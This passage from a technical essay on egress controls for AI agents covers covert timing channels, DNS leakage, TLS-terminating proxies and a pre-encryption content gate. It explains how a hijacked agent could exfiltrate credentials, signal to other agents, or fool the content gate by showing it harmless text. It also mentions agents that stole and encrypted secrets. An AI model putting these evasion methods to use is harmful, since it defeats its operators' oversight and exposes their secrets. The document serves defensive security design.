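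This order is too slow when a single message, such as one containing a credential, can do the damage. The operator can instead compare the harm each choice would do. At a precision of 8.7 per cent, about 10.5 honest agents are flagged for every compromised one. Refusing connections immediately is worthwhile if one compromised agent would do more than 10.5 times as much harm as interrupting one honest agent. Delaying a library upgrade by an hour does little harm, so immediate refusal is easily worthwhile for an agent that holds the password to a production database.

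The operator should also skip the early steps when an agent touches a decoy, when several suspects appear to be coordinating, or when nobody is available to follow up. OpenAI's agents kept collecting secrets for hours while an alert went unanswered. In these cases the detector should be able to refuse connections automatically and leave it to a person to restore them.

### Harm that looks like ordinary work

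Escalation doesn't begin if the metadata looks normal, as it would if the hijacked coding agent hid its code-host token in a pull request. Destructive requests can look just as normal, because a request to delete a colleague's branch goes to the same server as a request to read it and may be about as long.

An agent can also send information through the timing or choice of its requests, without putting it in any message. Security researchers call this a covert channel. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) traces the problem to the computer scientist Butler Lampson and argues that any claim about such a channel is a claim about its capacity, and so must include a number.

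*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calculates how much information an agent can convey through its web requests. An agent conveys log₂ k bits by choosing one of k pages, delays or download sizes. If it visits k pages in a chosen order, it can convey up to log₂(k!) bits, or almost 22 bits for ten pages. In the experiments, the choice of page best balanced capacity and reliability. Network delays disturbed the timing signals, and the agents' own planning disturbed the order and number of requests.

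A low-rate channel makes the arithmetic simple. If an agent sends one request every T seconds and chooses among k distinguishable delays, the rate is

R = log₂(k) / T

With four possible delays and an average of ten seconds between requests, R is 0.2 bits per second, or about 2 kB a day. The receiver must be able to see when the requests arrive, perhaps from the timestamps on public comments.

| What leaves | Size in bits | Time at 0.2 bits per second |
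|---|---|---|
| A 40-character token | 320 | 27 minutes |
| A 1 kB credential | 8,000 | 11 hours |
| A 16 MB archive | 128 million | 20 years |
| 1 TB of model weights | 8 trillion | 1.3 million years |

Noise lowers these rates. If network delays flip 11 per cent of the bits in a channel that carries one bit per request, its capacity falls by half. Agents can send data faster by cooperating, and 700 of them could send the archive in about 11 days if they divided it among themselves. Covert timing is therefore a serious threat to passwords but a negligible one to model weights.

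Name lookups can leak data much faster. A domain name may be up to 253 characters long, so if the resolver forwards every query, a single lookup can carry out a whole token. If the resolver answers only for the coding agent's three permitted names, the choice of name conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per lookup, and only to someone outside who can see which names the agent looks up.

*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents that tries to narrow covert channels, since it cannot eliminate them. It releases outside requests in fixed time windows, pads output to standard block sizes and limits rates. An exit that leaves traffic encrypted can do only part of this. It might let the agent open a connection to the code host only at the start of each minute. If nothing else about the connections varied, the agent could send one bit a minute by connecting or not, and a 40-character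 token would take over five hours. But message sizes also vary, and the exit cannot pad messages inside an encrypted session between the agent and the host.

### Reading content at a proxy

TLS termination exposes most of what the metadata leaves out. The operator could let the coding agent open pull requests on one repository but block it from deleting branches or posting comments. The proxy could also search outgoing text for known credentials.

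Both of the following designs require the agent's environment to trust a certificate authority that the operator controls. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes a system that creates a new authority for each sandbox, so an intruder who stole an authority's private key could impersonate websites only to the programs in that sandbox. The key stays in a separate process outside the sandbox.

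Cloudflare's proxy also adds credentials to requests after they leave the sandbox, so the hijacked coding agent would find no code-host token to steal in its environment. This may be a stronger reason to terminate TLS than inspecting the traffic, since the protection does not depend on recognising a theft. The agent can still misuse the credential through the proxy, so the operator needs rules on what each request may do.

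NVIDIA's sandbox software, OpenShell, terminates TLS by default. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder for each real key and substitutes the key only for authorised hosts, ports and paths. It also ties each permission to particular program files and denies a connection if a file's digest has changed. For web requests, the proxy checks that the site named inside the encrypted session matches the permitted destination. This blocks domain fronting, which an exit that reads only the SNI would miss.

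By default, though, a permitted destination without request rules accepts any method and path. When an operator has written rules, the proxy initially logs violations but still forwards the requests, so that the operator can test the rules before enforcing them. Anyone who quarantines an agent therefore has to check that enforcement is on.

Inspecting the content also has limits. A search for a known token will miss it if the agent rewrites it in another form, and OpenAI's agents encrypted their stolen archive before uploading it. A proxy can refuse files it cannot interpret, but it will then block some legitimate ones. It also cannot detect a deliberate flaw in the code of a well-formed pull request, and an agent can still send signals through the timing of its traffic unless the proxy changes that timing.

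Interception can also weaken the connection. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) cites a study that tested several intercepting devices and found that nearly all reduced the security of connections and many introduced severe vulnerabilities. The same study found interception about ten times as common as earlier estimates had suggested. These results predate the Cloudflare and NVIDIA designs, so they do not establish how secure those are. In those designs too, the agent has to rely on the proxy to check the real server's certificate.

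Researchers have proposed versions of TLS that would reduce this dependence. In some, the client decides which devices between it and the server may read or change the traffic. In another, each device reports its security settings to the client. The extra work makes connections slower to set up.

Termination also fails when a server requires a client certificate, because the proxy cannot supply one on the client's behalf. OpenShell lets the operator skip termination for those destinations, but it then cannot inspect the traffic or substitute keys.

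### Reading content before encryption

Connection Escrow, which holds each new connection for a verdict, has an optional content gate that avoids the second TLS session. Gopalakrishna built it on the fact that a program hands readable text to its TLS library, which then encrypts it. The gate works in four steps:

1. A small program in the kernel watches the library's write function and copies up to 16 KiB of each write before encryption.
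2. The interceptor matches the copy to a network connection and holds the encrypted records that the write produces.
3. A scoring model reads the copy and decides whether to allow it.
4. The interceptor releases the records if the model approves, and otherwise resets the connection.

The agent's software still checks the real server's certificate, and the interceptor never has an encryption key. But the operator reads the text, so the gate has the same privacy implications as a terminating proxy, and whoever runs the scoring model can see any passwords in the text.

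The first version of Gopalakrishna's gate checked only the first encrypted record on each connection and let the rest through, which was a mistake because web clients reuse connections. In a test, an agent sent a harmless request and then, over the same connection, one containing a number that resembled a payment card's. The server received both. The revised gate checks every write, and it allowed the harmless request and blocked the other.

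The result was the same for a program that used a shared copy of the OpenSSL library, one with OpenSSL built in and one written in Go. In another test, with two simultaneous connections, the gate blocked only the one carrying the secret. These tests show that the gate can stop a chosen message, but not how well it would recognise a theft, because the scoring model was a simple placeholder that looked for signs such as sensitive words and card-like numbers.

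The prototype has other gaps. The tests used TLS 1.2 on a single machine. The scoring model receives only the first 16 KiB of a long write, and it needs another decoder to read the compressed headers of HTTP/2, which many websites use. Some TLS libraries need their own probe. If the gate gets no readable text for an encrypted record, it blocks the record, so an unsupported program loses its connection instead of escaping inspection.

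Hostile code is a more basic problem, because the content gate reads text from memory that the code controls. The code can pass harmless text through the watched function while sending something else, or change the text after the gate has copied it. Gopalakrishna therefore recommends the content gate against hostile input to an honest agent, and relies on the connection gate against hostile code. If an injected instruction leads an agent to write its own program, that program counts as hostile code, so the content gate may stop protecting against an attack partway through.

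For an agent that runs unfamiliar packages, a terminating proxy is a safer way to read content than the content gate. The proxy sits outside the agent's environment and reads what arrives, so hostile code cannot show it one message and send another. The code can still disguise or encrypt the data inside its request. The content gate suits an agent whose operator chose all of its software and wants to keep the session with the server intact.

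### Harms and measures

The table compares the measures against specific harms. "Unseen" means the measure does nothing to prevent the harm, even if it leaves a log entry. The second column assumes a resolver that answers only for permitted names, and the last assumes a terminating proxy that enforces its rules.

| Harm | Default deny at an authorised exit | Bandwidth and rate caps | Cutting a shared channel | Reading content at a proxy |
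|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential sent to an unlisted server | Stopped | Unseen | Unseen | Stopped if the proxy recognises it |
| Data sent out through name lookups | Stopped, except for choices among permitted names | Slowed if the cap covers lookups | Unseen | Unseen |
| Scan of many outside machines | Stopped | Slowed by a limit on new destinations | Unseen | Unseen |
| Large theft through a permitted service | Unseen | Slowed | Unseen | Stopped if the proxy recognises it |
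| Credential inside an ordinary pull request | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Stopped if the proxy recognises it |
| Deletion of files on a permitted service | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Stopped by rules on requests |
| Messages between agents in a shared store | Unseen | Unseen if they are short | Stopped in that store | Stopped if the proxy recognises them |
| Signals in the timing of permitted requests | Unseen | Slowed by a limit on connections | Stopped only between agents that relied on that channel | Unseen |
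| Damage inside the agent's own environment | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
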